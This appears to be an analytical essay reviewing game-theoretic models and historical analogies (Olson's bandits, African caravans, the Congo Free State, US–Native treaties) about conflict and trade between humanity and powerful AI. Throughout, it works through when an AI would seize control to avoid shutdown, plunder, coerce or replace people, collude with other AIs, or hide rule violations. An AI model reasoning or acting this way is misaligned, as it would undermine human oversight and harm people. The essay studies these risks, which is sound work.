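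Salib and Goldstein limit the argument to moderately powerful AI: systems that might defeat humanity but would run a real risk in trying. People can control a weaker system without offering it anything. A system that could reliably overpower everyone might have no use for a deal, and in that case, they write, "We are dead either way." They think moderately powerful AI could include systems much cleverer than people. But we can learn little from their games about an agent that people cannot resist.

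One analysis starts from today's law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company may delete or retrain an AI that has unwanted goals, and the police and courts would take the company's side if the AI resisted. The AI therefore has a reason to strike first. The analysis models this conflict as a game in which each side can ignore the other or try to disempower it permanently. Deleting or retraining the AI counts as an attempt by people to disempower it.

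| | People ignore the AI | People attack the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI ignores people | Each gets 3,000 | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 |
| AI attacks people | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 | Each gets 1,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by not attacking. Attacking is better for it in both cases, and the same is true for people, so both attack. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

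The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other orders are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The equal payoffs suit two sides of similar strength. If the AI were much stronger, it would lose less in a war and have less reason to avoid one.

An obvious remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted. The AI then chooses between attacking and obeying, and people choose between ignoring it and putting it to work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the right moves 1,500 of the payoff from people to an AI that obeys. The AI gets 1,500 for obeying and would get 1,000 for attacking. People get 3,500 for putting it to work and would get 3,000 for ignoring it, so neither side gains by changing what it is doing.

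This peace is fragile. It holds only if the AI gets more than 1,000 for obeying and people keep more than 3,000, and both amounts must come out of the 5,000 that people could otherwise have taken. Suppose a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. After giving the AI 1,000, people would have only 2,999 left, so they would do better to ignore it. But if they ignore it, the AI gets 3,999 by attacking and 3,000 by behaving well, so it attacks. No version of the right can then keep the peace, even though attacking has become less profitable for both sides.

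The right also burdens people without benefiting them, so they would be tempted to withdraw it later. An AI that expected this would have the same incentives as if it had never been given the right.

Contracts make both sides better off. Suppose an AI wants computing time to pursue its own goals, and people want a vaccine. Without an enforceable contract, whichever side delivers first risks getting nothing in return. If a court will enforce the deal, each side gains 3 units from it. A successful attack would bring 5,000 units, far more than a single contract. But a completed contract can lead to another, and an attack would end all future trade. After 1,667 contracts, each side would have gained more than 5,000 units.

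### How patient would they have to be?

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds before cooperation won. That is true only if both sides are patient enough. With a discount factor of δ per round, even endless trade is worth no more than

3 ÷ (1 − δ).

Endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth 3,000, so attacking remains better however long the trade could go on. How much patience a δ of 0.9994 requires depends on the length of a round. If the two sides trade every day, they must value a gain a year from now at about 80 percent of the same gain today. If they trade once a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough.

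So the argument holds only if the yearly gains from trade are large compared with everything an attacker could seize. The 5,000 assigned to those resources has to include the value of what the winner could do with them in the future, as well as their value on the day of victory. An AI that planned to build factories across the solar system might put a very high value on winning soon.

The trade must also have no known end. If both sides knew it would stop after round 10,000, each would prefer to attack in that round instead of collecting a last 3 units. Each would then want to attack in round 9,999, before the other could, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If people could see that an AI would stop needing them in ten years, they might act before then.

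In Powell's example, people attacked because waiting would have reduced their share of income from 56 to 44 percent. Peaceful trade could prevent such a war if it added more to total income than the 12 percent people stood to lose, and kept adding it after the AI systems became stronger. There would then be enough to give both sides what they could get by fighting. But the AI systems may have the least use for human work once they are stronger.

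Trade seems to reduce conflict among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners. In all these cases, each side had goods or money that the other would want for the foreseeable future.

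### An AI that people might switch off

A simpler model gives a much bleaker answer. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an AI that earns one unit of reward in each period while it is running. People shut it down with probability q in each period. The AI can end this risk by seizing control, which costs it C and uses up one period. If its discount factor is δ, cooperating is worth 1 ÷ (1 − δ(1 − q)) and taking over is worth δ ÷ (1 − δ) − C. The AI therefore takes over if C is less than

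δ ÷ (1 − δ) − 1 ÷ (1 − δ(1 − q)).

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown in each period, the AI would give up to 99 − 50.25 = 48.75 periods of reward to be safe. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, it would give up fewer than four. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50 percent risk, it wouldn't take over even if doing so carried no penalty.

Saklakov then lets people choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first. If the AI would lose nothing by taking over, people can't safely trust it, and an AI that expects them to shut it down has no reason to hold back. Saklakov concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would be worse off after a takeover, for instance because it cares about people.

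Much of this bleakness comes from two assumptions, one of which is that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that a takeover can fail, and that an AI that fails gets nothing. In the main example, cooperating is worth 50.25 and a certain victory is worth 99, so an AI with an even chance of success expects only 49.5 from trying. It would stay peaceful even if the attempt had no other downside. Salib and Goldstein have in mind an AI that could fail in this way, while Saklakov's model fits an AI that has little to fear from people.

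The other assumption is that neither side can offer the other anything. Suppose the AI would lose 20 units in a takeover, leaving the takeover worth 79 to it. If people gave the AI 60 percent more reward in each period, cooperating would be worth about 80 and the AI would have no reason to rebel. Fearon's point applies here too. If both sides would give something up to avoid a war, there is room for a deal, so an AI that prefers war to its present treatment might still prefer some other treatment to war.

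People could also reduce the risk of shutdown. If it fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent in each period, the AI would give up only about 8 periods of reward to remove it. With no risk, it wouldn't take over even if it had to give up no reward to do so. This seems to contradict Salib and Goldstein's finding that protection from deletion does little good, but Saklakov's AI earns the same reward before and after a takeover, so it gains safety but no land, energy or computers. An AI that also wanted those would still have a reason to fight after people had promised never to switch it off.

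### Who would enforce the deal?

A government might promise never to switch an AI off, but the next government might break that promise. Salib and Goldstein accept that people and AI systems could not just sign a contract not to attack each other. If one side broke it by destroying the other, the loser could not sue, and there might be no court left to hear the case. They therefore rely on small contracts, such as one to deliver a vaccine, because a court could order an AI that failed to deliver to pay damages.

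But small contracts depend on a broader peace between people and AI systems. A court can make an AI pay only while people can seize its money or its computers. A strong enough AI might keep thousands of minor contracts and then ignore the one judgment that mattered to it, much as the United States broke treaties with Native American nations when it wanted their land. AI systems would face a similar risk from people, because human legislatures could cancel AI systems' rights by majority vote.

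In Salib and Goldstein's final game, this danger remains even with contracts. Both sides do best by trading, but if either expects an attack, its best response is to attack too. Peace and war can therefore each be stable, and which one results depends largely on what each side expects. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help here, because police, judges and companies mostly follow it by default and everyone knows this. Fearon thinks two sides who would both prefer to trade should be able to solve such a problem by talking, but that may be too hopeful for people and an AI who suspect each other of lying.

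To build trust, they suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. People could still force such weak systems to work for nothing, so an AI might take giving up that power as evidence of good faith. This makes sense as a signal, but owners keep everything their AI systems earn while people can still control them, and contract rights would give part of those earnings away. An AI might also reason that the people who made the sacrifice won't be in charge forever.

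Secrecy would make the arrangement less stable. Salib and Goldstein oppose a general right to privacy for AI systems, because people who couldn't tell how capable an AI was might underestimate it, as Russia underestimated Japan.

### Could trade make an AI too strong?

An AI that can own property can save money and spend it on computers, weapons or political influence. It might trade peacefully until it no longer needed to, and then attack. Its rights would then have prevented an early war that people had some chance of winning, but led to a later one that they were bound to lose.

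Salib and Goldstein take this possibility seriously, but they think that rights would reduce the danger overall. In their model, war is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights delay it. Their conclusion depends heavily on that near-certainty. Suppose that with rights there is a 20 percent chance of war, and that the AI, having grown stronger, would win 90 percent of the time. People then have an 18 percent chance of defeat. Suppose also that without rights, each side would have an even chance of winning a war. If war were certain without rights, people would face a 50 percent chance of defeat, so rights would make them much safer. But if the chance of war without rights were only 30 percent, the chance of defeat would be 15 percent, and rights would make people less safe even though they made war less likely.

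These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But people who expect to keep control of AI by other means have less reason to accept the proposal than people who expect a war.

To stop AI systems from becoming too strong, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AI systems' rights. An AI could lose its property or its right to trade if it improved its own abilities without human oversight, bought weapons or invested in political influence. It might also have to report what it used its computing power for. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, since a violation might do no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely, because they could soon outnumber people.

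AI systems have something to lose under this arrangement, so the threat of punishment deters them more than it would deter a system that expects deletion anyway. But the duties would constrain an AI only while people could detect and punish violations. An AI good at hiding its activities might gain more from one successful violation than it would lose from several fines.

They also suggest making war more damaging for the AI. People could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, since people can live without those chips more easily than an AI can. In the earlier example, where the stronger side had a 99 percent chance of winning, raising its losses from fighting from 0.02 to 0.2 would raise the most that people could get from 3 to 21 percent. But the system would have to survive a surprise attack, or the AI would destroy it first. It could also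 go off by mistake.

Giving AI systems legal rights might lead people to lose control without a war. Suppose AI systems begin with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 30 percent a year while people's grows by 3 percent. After about 20 years, the AI systems would own half of all wealth without having broken any contracts. People would be richer than at the start, and the courts would have protected the AI systems' property throughout.

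Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that people might find it hard to take rights back from AI systems that had become part of everyday life. They reply that people would probably unite against AI systems that had done something terrifying, such as trying to seize power and failing. That is plausible after a failed coup, but AI systems that bought one more company or power station every week might never cause such alarm. By the time most people wanted to cancel the systems' rights, the systems could afford better lawyers and larger political campaigns than anyone who opposed them.

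## Would an unbeatable agent have reason to keep people productive?

The bargains that Salib and Goldstein propose depend on people being able to do the AI some damage. They don't expect these bargains to work with an AI that could overpower everyone at no risk to itself. But even that AI could not seize next year's harvest today. To get it, the AI would have to leave some people alive, fed and willing to plant it.

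### Robbers who settle down

Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) begins with a puzzle from 1920s China, when warlords ruled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though the bandits soon moved on and Feng robbed people year after year.

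Olson argues that a passing robber has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next robber would take it. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A robber who controls a territory and expects to stay can get more by taking only part of what people make, so that they keep making it. He also gains from protecting them against other robbers.

Suppose people would produce 100 units if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax reduces that by one unit. A ruler who takes 50 percent gets half of 50 units, or 25. At either 40 or 60 percent he would get only 24, so a selfish ruler stops at 50 percent. The people keep the other 25 units, a quarter of what they could have had in a peaceful country without taxes. But they are better off with the ruler than with roving bandits if the bandits would have discouraged them from producing more than 10 units and then taken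 most of those.

The ruler will also pay for roads and drains, but not enough of them. Since he receives half of any extra income, he will spend a dollar on a road only if it raises people's income by at least two dollars. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk. Ranchers raise cattle for meat, though, so the comparison offers limited reassurance about how the ruler would treat people.

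A ruler who cared a little about his subjects would take less. If he valued each unit they kept at a tenth of a unit of his own, his best tax rate in this example would fall to about 44 percent and leave them with 31 units.

Olson did not think self-interest made dictators safe. A ruler who expects to lose power within a year gains by confiscating anything worth more than a year's tax on it, and so turns back into a roving bandit. He can promise not to do this, but no judge can hold him to it. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had respected their subjects' property.

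The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different doubt in *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), on the blog Marginal Revolution. Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power more than revenue, and a ruler may keep people poor for fear that a richer and freer population would overthrow him. An AI might have the same fear as long as people could build a rival to it, and would then have a reason to ban chip factories and engineering schools, no matter how much tax they brought in.

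### Punishment and escape

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026) applies Olson's reasoning to an AI that cares nothing for people. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. Thompson asks how the AI would get the zinc in a series of cases, with people weaker in each case than in the last.

At first, people can still punish theft, perhaps by fining the AI or cutting off its electricity. The AI would rather steal than pay, but would rather pay than steal and be punished. It therefore trades if it expects people to punish theft. People will do so only if they would lose less by punishing the theft than by letting it go. If a theft would lose them 50 units and punishing it would lose them 30, they would punish it, so the AI buys its zinc. If the AI takes only 20 units' worth, they let it go. Thompson compares this to societies putting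 up with some crime. An AI might exploit this by stealing many small amounts, although people who expected more thefts would have a reason to punish an early one at a loss.

In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move to nearby areas ruled by other AIs. In each period, the local AI can take everything or only a smaller share, which Thompson calls skimming. If it ever takes everything, people flee, and much of their ability to produce zinc goes with them.

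Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything at once, T what it gets in each period by skimming, and s what it gets in each later period after people have fled. If its discount factor is δ, skimming for ever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T ÷ (1 − δ),

and taking everything is worth S + δs ÷ (1 − δ). The AI skims if

T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

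δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is what the AI gains immediately by taking everything instead of skimming. The left side is how much its takings fall the next period if it takes everything, discounted by one period. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI skims when 90δ is at least 60, so the discount factor δ must be at least 0.67. If δ is 0.8, skimming is worth 200 and taking everything is worth 140.

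People survive in this case, but they don't get to trade. Thompson assumes that the AI gains less from buying zinc than from any kind of theft, including theft from people who have little left. The AI takes from them and gives nothing in return, and they stay because the rival would take more.

The threat to leave is effective only if the AI would lose enough when people left. They could take their skills with them, but not their mines or fields. Suppose the AI mostly wanted the land and could get 50 units per period from it after everyone had gone (s = 50). The discount factor would then have to be at least 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, which is impossible, so the AI would take everything however patient it was.

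It might also stop people from leaving. Around three million people left East Germany before 1961, and its government responded by building a wall.

### Would several AIs compete for people?

Thompson treats the amount that each AI skims as fixed, but real competition might reduce it, because an AI could attract more people by taking less from each. Thompson also notes that people could not escape by switching AIs if the AIs colluded, which they might, judging by the model's arithmetic.

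Suppose two AIs each rule half of humanity and skim 40 units per period. If one lowers its demands slightly, everyone moves to it and it collects 70 units in that period. The other then competes, which leaves each with 10 units per period from then on. The earlier formula applies, with 70 in place of 100. Colluding yields at least as much as undercutting if 60δ is at least 30, or δ is at least 0.5. Skimming required a discount factor of at least 0.67, so with these numbers any two AIs patient enough to spare people would also be patient enough to collude against them.

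Collusion is harder in larger groups. If ten AIs shared the same 80 units, each would get 8 by colluding, or 70 by undercutting the others once and perhaps 2 per period after that. They would collude only if their discount factors were at least 0.91. Secret discounts would also make collusion harder, because the other AIs might not notice them in time to respond. But people move house slowly, so an AI that undercut its rivals might gain few new subjects before they matched its offer. Copies of a single model might also predict and trust one another easily.

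Having many AIs is not necessarily better for people than having one. In Thompson's model, each AI can keep the others out of its territory. But if five AIs could all rob the same village, any of them that left the villagers 60 units would be leaving those units for the other four to take, as with Olson's roving bandits. People would do best with many AIs that could defend their own territories, did not collude and allowed people to leave. It is hard to see who would maintain all of those conditions if people could not.

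### A single AI with no rivals

In the third case, one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. Thompson replaces skimming with taxation, and the condition for restraint stays the same (with these numbers, a discount factor of at least 0.67). The AI collects less after total confiscation because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass this test easily, because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. But an AI that survives could still lose power. If it has a discount factor of 0.95 and a one-in-three chance of losing control in each period, it values next period's taxes at only 0.95 × 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.63 of today's, so it takes everything now. Even rebellions and rival AI projects with little chance of success could therefore lead a ruling AI to treat people worse.

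Some researchers hope to train AI systems that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that such an AI would plunder people if it became powerful anyway. This is a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against the AI being less likely to spend years working to become unbeatable.

Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for example by setting a maximum tax, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. But nobody could enforce the limit, just as no judge could make one of Olson's dictators keep a promise.

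### The option of replacing people

Thompson's model omits the possibility that an AI ruling everyone would remove people and use their land, energy and materials for machines that produce more than people do.

Suppose this costs the AI K = 100 units once, after counting anything it seizes from people in the process, and brings in R = 60 units in each later period. Replacing people is then worth

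−K + δR ÷ (1 − δ).

The table compares the AI's three options, keeping the earlier numbers for the first two.

| Discount factor | Take everything | Tax people for ever | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −40 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 200 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 440 |

Taxing people is the AI's best option only if its discount factor is between about 0.67 and (T + K) ÷ (R + K) = 140 ÷ 160 = 0.875. A less patient AI plunders them, and a more patient one replaces them. A long life, which Thompson counts on to restrain an AI, would therefore make replacement more attractive, because the AI would have longer to recover what it had spent on the machines.

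That range can easily disappear. Suppose replacing people with machines costs 100 units, but the AI can seize 100 units from them as it does so. The seizure covers the cost of the machines, and at a discount factor of 0.8, replacing people is worth 240 units, more than the 200 from taxing them. Taxation beats plunder only at discount factors above 0.67, and at all of those, replacing people beats taxation. With these numbers, no level of patience would make taxing people the best choice.

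People are safe from replacement at every level of patience only if their taxes (T) are worth at least as much to the AI as the best other use of the resources they need (R), after allowing for anything the AI could seize. This might be true at first but not later. At a discount factor of 0.85, the AI would tax people if replacing them cost 100, but replace them once the cost fell below about 73. An AI that kept improving its robots would probably reach that point.

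Thompson thinks people would remain worth taxing because of comparative advantage. The AI could use its processing power for interstellar engineering and leave the zinc to people. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that people would produce more than they need to live, and an AI could tax only that surplus. Olson mentions that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond subsistence to support the guards.

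The model does not show that an AI would kill people it no longer needed. It might leave them alone if they used very few resources or if it could put its machines somewhere else. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through pollution. Thompson suggests that they could pay it to pollute less, but paying it would be hard because it needs nothing from them.

### Payment in advance

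Thompson's last case is an AI that has only one chance to rob people, perhaps because many other AIs have claims on the same zinc. It has no future taxes to protect. People respond by producing only enough to live on. The AI can then steal very little, so if it wants more zinc it has to pay for it in advance.

This case adapts a model from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of trade in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to obtain ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. They were often stronger than the villages they visited, controlled the supply of guns and could escape to the coast with whatever they stole. Villagers kept their stocks low by leaving the rubber and wax in the forest until a caravan had paid for them. They also preferred to be paid in alcohol, tobacco or cloth, which they soon used up,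 so that a caravan could not return and steal the payment back.

Suppose a caravan can earn 20 units by staying at home, 10 by robbing a village with empty stores, and 30 by trading on credit, but must wait for the 30. It will trade if its discount factor for the wait is more than 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. If the village had 60 units in store, the caravan would rob it instead. The villagers have a reason to deliver what they owe, because otherwise the caravan will come back and take what little they have.

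Credit also gave the caravans a reason to protect the villages that owed them goods. By the end of the century, the remote interior was supplying nearly $4 million a year in legitimate exports through Angola. Competition helped determine how much the villagers got. Leeson reasons that a caravan with a monopoly could have paid them barely more than subsistence, but one traveller complained that people who had plenty of cloth refused to sell or asked more than he could afford.

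The arrangement could not protect people whom traders wanted as slaves, because they were already there to be seized, whereas goods could be left unproduced until a buyer had paid. Travellers rarely reported this kind of credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a major export, but often reported it in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. The same limit would apply to an AI that wanted land or sunlight, which it could take whether or not anyone worked.

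If the AI is patient enough, people receive their highest possible payoff, the one from free trade, even though Thompson presents this as their worst situation. They do so mainly because they can refuse to produce. Thompson gives them no choices under the single ruling AI, but if they could refuse to work there too, they might bargain for lower taxes. And if the AI in the last case could force them to work, it would not need to pay in advance.

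### Could an AI force people to work?

Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, making it "a rational slave-owner rather than a rational autocrat". It would give people food, healthcare and education as long as doing so increased what it could extract from them. Thompson sees this as some protection against pointless cruelty, but it would not protect people from cruelty that increased output.

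Such cruelty was common in the Congo Free State, the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, where private companies collected rubber, which African villagers had sold to the caravans on credit. Demand for rubber had risen sharply after the invention of the pneumatic tyre in 1890. As Lowes and Montero describe in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, two companies received exclusive rights over large areas in 1892. They set rubber quotas, which their militias and the colony's army enforced. Village chiefs who would not cooperate were killed and replaced with outsiders who would. The companies still needed people to fetch rubber from the forest, but they didn't have to pay for it in advance, because they could terrorise people into fetching it.

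Unlike the caravans, the companies stayed and had enough armed men to check on every village. An AI with cameras and robots everywhere would be more like the companies, so the African credit system is weak evidence about how it would behave.

The companies also fit Olson's argument poorly. One had a 30-year contract, which should have given it a reason to keep people healthy and productive. Historians estimate that about 10 million people, half of Congo's population, died between 1880 and 1920, though this covers the whole country and a much longer period than the two concessions' 14 years. Lowes and Montero found that people living just inside the old boundaries still have worse education, health and wealth than people just outside them. The companies' European agents earned more when they delivered more rubber, which may have made them care more about that year's quota than about the company's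 future. An AI that ruled through many subordinate systems could create the same problem if it rewarded each one for short-term results.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) explains why more valuable work can lead to worse treatment. In the paper's model, an employer can spend money on "guns", meaning anything that makes a job harder to refuse, such as guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. A worker who could get 10 units elsewhere but would suffer a punishment worth 6 for leaving will accept a job worth only 4. An employer who wants more effort has to reward success more often, and so saves more by using threats to keep the rewards small. Employers for whom work is more productive therefore use more coercion, and workers are worse off with them.

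Thompson's AI spares people because their output is valuable. By Acemoglu and Wolitzky's reasoning, it would also coerce them more the more valuable their output was, unless they had somewhere better to go, which they wouldn't if a single AI ruled everywhere. When Europe's population fell after the Black Death, many serfs in the west could find work in towns, and serfdom declined. In eastern Europe, forced labour increased as the population fell. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the scarcity of workers there raised the price of crops more than it improved workers' alternatives.

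Work is harder to compel when its quality is hard to check. Anyone can weigh a basket of rubber, but it is hard to tell whether a nurse is being gentle or an engineer has mentioned her best idea. Forced workers also have little reason to learn skills that are useful only to their master, since greater productivity brings more coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain why coercion is relatively rare in work that needs care or specialised skill. If an AI valued people's judgement or creativity, it might have to offer them decent terms. But it would also be better than any human master at noticing when someone was holding back.

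### An AI that fears its own helpers

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) argues that an AI might never become unbeatable if it were afraid to build the things that would make it so. In the paper's model, any agent can take everything from a weaker one. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power and can gain it only by switching on a second AI that specialises in acquiring power. The second AI would be stronger and would want power instead of paperclips, so it would take the first AI's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI therefore leaves it switched off, for the same reason that people should hesitate to switch on a powerful AI of their own.

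The AI would still build research AIs, which can't seize anything. But it would have to get all its resources through voluntary trade, so Gans concludes that it could not make people worse off. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) likewise questions the assumption that capable AI systems would naturally try to improve themselves.

The paperclip AI could try giving its helper the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. Gans replies that the helper could never be sure it had collected enough power, and might keep using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. This is plausible if an AI finds it as hard to specify goals as people do, but a superintelligence might be much better at it. Gans also grants that his argument fails if an AI can make itself more powerful while keeping its original goals, since it would then need no helper. Thompson assumes that the AI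 is strong enough to control any that it creates.

An AI might switch on a helper even if it could not rely on controlling it. Suppose the AI can make a thousand paperclips by trading peacefully, a billion with a loyal helper, and none if the helper betrays it. If it cares only about the average number of paperclips, it will switch the helper on whenever the chance of loyalty is better than one in a million. Gans's result holds because in his model that chance is zero. His result also covers only what a paperclip AI would build, and a government that wanted to win a war might build a power-seeking AI itself.

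## What happened when stronger groups and species met weaker ones?

In the models so far, a stronger party may trade with a weaker one, tax it, rob it or replace it, depending on numbers the modeller chooses. Stronger peoples and species have met weaker ones many times, so we can also look at which of these they did and what made them switch.

### From buying land to taking it

The United States acquired most of its territory from Native American nations, at first mainly by purchase and later mainly by force. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why the two sides came to fight more often even though both lost so much by fighting.

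Their model resembles Fearon's theory of war but includes the cost of negotiating, so a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting does not always exist. In *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, Benson (2006) uses the same model to explain wars among Native nations.

Suppose settlers would take land worth 50 units from a Native nation if they went to war. Fighting would cost the settlers 40 units and the nation 60, while negotiating would cost each side 10. The settlers expect a net gain of 10 from war, so they will accept a treaty only if it gives them land worth at least 20 more than they pay for it. The nation expects to lose 110 in a war, including the land, so it will give up as much as 100 by treaty. The table shows what happens if distant taxpayers supply an army, cutting the settlers' own cost of fighting to 5, and if negotiating becomes harder and costs each side 35.

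| Situation | Least the settlers will accept | Most the nation will give up |
|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 20 | 100 |
| Taxpayers supply an army | 55 | 100 |
| Negotiating is harder | 45 | 75 |
| Both changes | 80 | 75 |

In this example, the army forces the nation to accept a worse treaty but doesn't cause a war by itself. War becomes unavoidable only when negotiating is also hard.

Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes the journalist John Tierney's summary of Anderson and McChesney's counts of treaties and battles between the United States and Native nations. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties, and then the treaties stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* dates the shift towards warfare to about 1830.

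The US government kept making treaties with Native American nations after battles became common, and for several decades it negotiated with some nations while it fought others. It made 71 treaties between 1831 and 1837, 53 between 1852 and 1858, and about 370 in all before Congress ended the practice in 1871. Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, puts the army's battles and skirmishes with Native Americans at more than 1,500 by the end of the century.

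Anderson and McChesney use both changes in the table to explain the growing violence. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the eastern nations were mostly farmers whose neighbours recognised their rights to particular land. The Plains nations followed the bison, so it was harder to establish who could sell what. A standing army also made fighting much cheaper for the settlers who wanted land, and created officers whose careers depended on having someone to fight. In 1792, Thomas Jefferson had written that if a few intruders' settlements led to a war, they would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes".

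The timing fits this explanation only loosely. Tierney dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative and an article from the Independent Institute date it to the end of the Civil War in 1865. An army that began in 1865 can't explain why battles already outnumbered treaties in the 1840s and 1850s. The settler population also grew quickly, from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Between 1790 and 1871, even sparse settlement in the next county made a nation more likely to cede its land within the decade.

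### What power did to the price

Treaties between the United States and Native nations became harsher before war became common, as we would expect if growing power mostly worsens the terms of a deal. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) used a computer to compare the wording of about 600 treaties and similar agreements from 1784 to 1911 and ranked them by how much they demanded of the Native signatories. He found that the terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the Native nations weaker. He found little sign that the reform of 1871, which gave the House of Representatives more say, was the turning point historians had thought it might have been.

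*The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) reached a similar conclusion about money, finding that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. Anderson chaired Wood's thesis committee, so the thesis is not an independent test of Anderson's theory. Spirling's study is stronger support because it comes from outside that group and uses different evidence.

The Independent Institute's article gives the example of the Santee Sioux, who sold 24 million acres in Minnesota in 1851 for $1,410,000, or about 6 cents an acre. The government's minimum price for public land was then $1.25 an acre. The government then failed to pay what it had promised. When the crops also failed in 1862, the Sioux tried to take the land back and lost.

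Spirling concludes that particular institutions matter little to a weaker party facing overwhelming power, though US treaties with Native Americans had milder terms while the United States was weak. This conclusion counts against proposals to keep peace with AI through law, but less so against Salib and Goldstein's, which is meant for an earlier period, before AI has such power.

A count of treaties and battles also makes the early years look more peaceful than they were, because it treats treaties as trade regardless of how the government obtained them. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without the nation's authorisation, signed a treaty that gave up its land in the southeast. The army later marched the nation's people west.

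Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, replace the choice between raiding and trading with a sequence. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, including threats and settling in ways that drive away game. The Native nation then decides how hard to resist. Finally, the settlers offer a payment for the land, and the nation either accepts it or goes to war. In this model, settlers use violence before bargaining so that they can pay less, which means coercion and trade go together. Outside supporters who make resistance easier reduce the violence and raise the payment. A nation that depends heavily on the settlers' goods is less likely to have its land seized outright, because the settlers can get the land by making an offer the nation will accept. If people came to depend on AI systems for medicine or food, they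 might likewise find it easy to keep the peace, but on poor terms.

Even a government that wanted to keep a treaty could not always control its own citizens, which made the commitment problem especially hard to solve. In 1851, more than 100 nations in California agreed to cede about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost their land without payment. Senator Weller of California explained that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that the whole army could not keep miners out once they wanted it.

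### A century of peace in Acadia

The Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy in what is now eastern Canada, lived beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century with almost no violence. The Acadians grew from 500 people in 1671 to 16,000 in 1755. The Mi'kmaq had numbered at least 3,000 before Europeans arrived and fell to fewer than 2,500, mostly because of diseases that were new to them. By 1755 the settlers were well armed and outnumbered the Mi'kmaq by more than six to one. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, ask why the Acadians didn't use this advantage.

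Trade was part of the reason for the peace. The Mi'kmaq trapped furs and exchanged them for food, cloth and tools from the Acadians, who could get the furs to buyers in Europe and New England. But Candela and Geloso point out that the fur trade in other parts of North America was more than 20 times as large, and that settlers there often went to war with the people who supplied the furs. Comparative advantage did not keep the peace by itself.

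Candela and Geloso give most of the credit to the weakness of the state. In 1665 the French crown sent 1,200 soldiers to Quebec, a colony of only about 3,200 people, and taxpayers across the French empire paid for their campaign against the Mohawks. The Acadians got almost no such help, so they would have had to fight and pay for any war themselves.

Suppose a war would cost 1,000 units and win land worth 500, which would go to ten families. If those families had to pay for the war, each would spend 100 to gain 50, so they would stay at home. If 10,000 taxpayers shared the cost, each would pay a tenth of a unit and hardly notice, and the ten families would demand the war even though it would destroy just as much.

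The way the two peoples made decisions also made it hard for a small group to start a war. Acadian heads of household met in parish assemblies that usually reached near-unanimous decisions, and Mi'kmaw chiefs had to agree unanimously on war and peace. Neither the assemblies nor the chiefs could easily force anyone to obey. Intermarriage and a shared jargon also made it easier for the two peoples to deal with each other.

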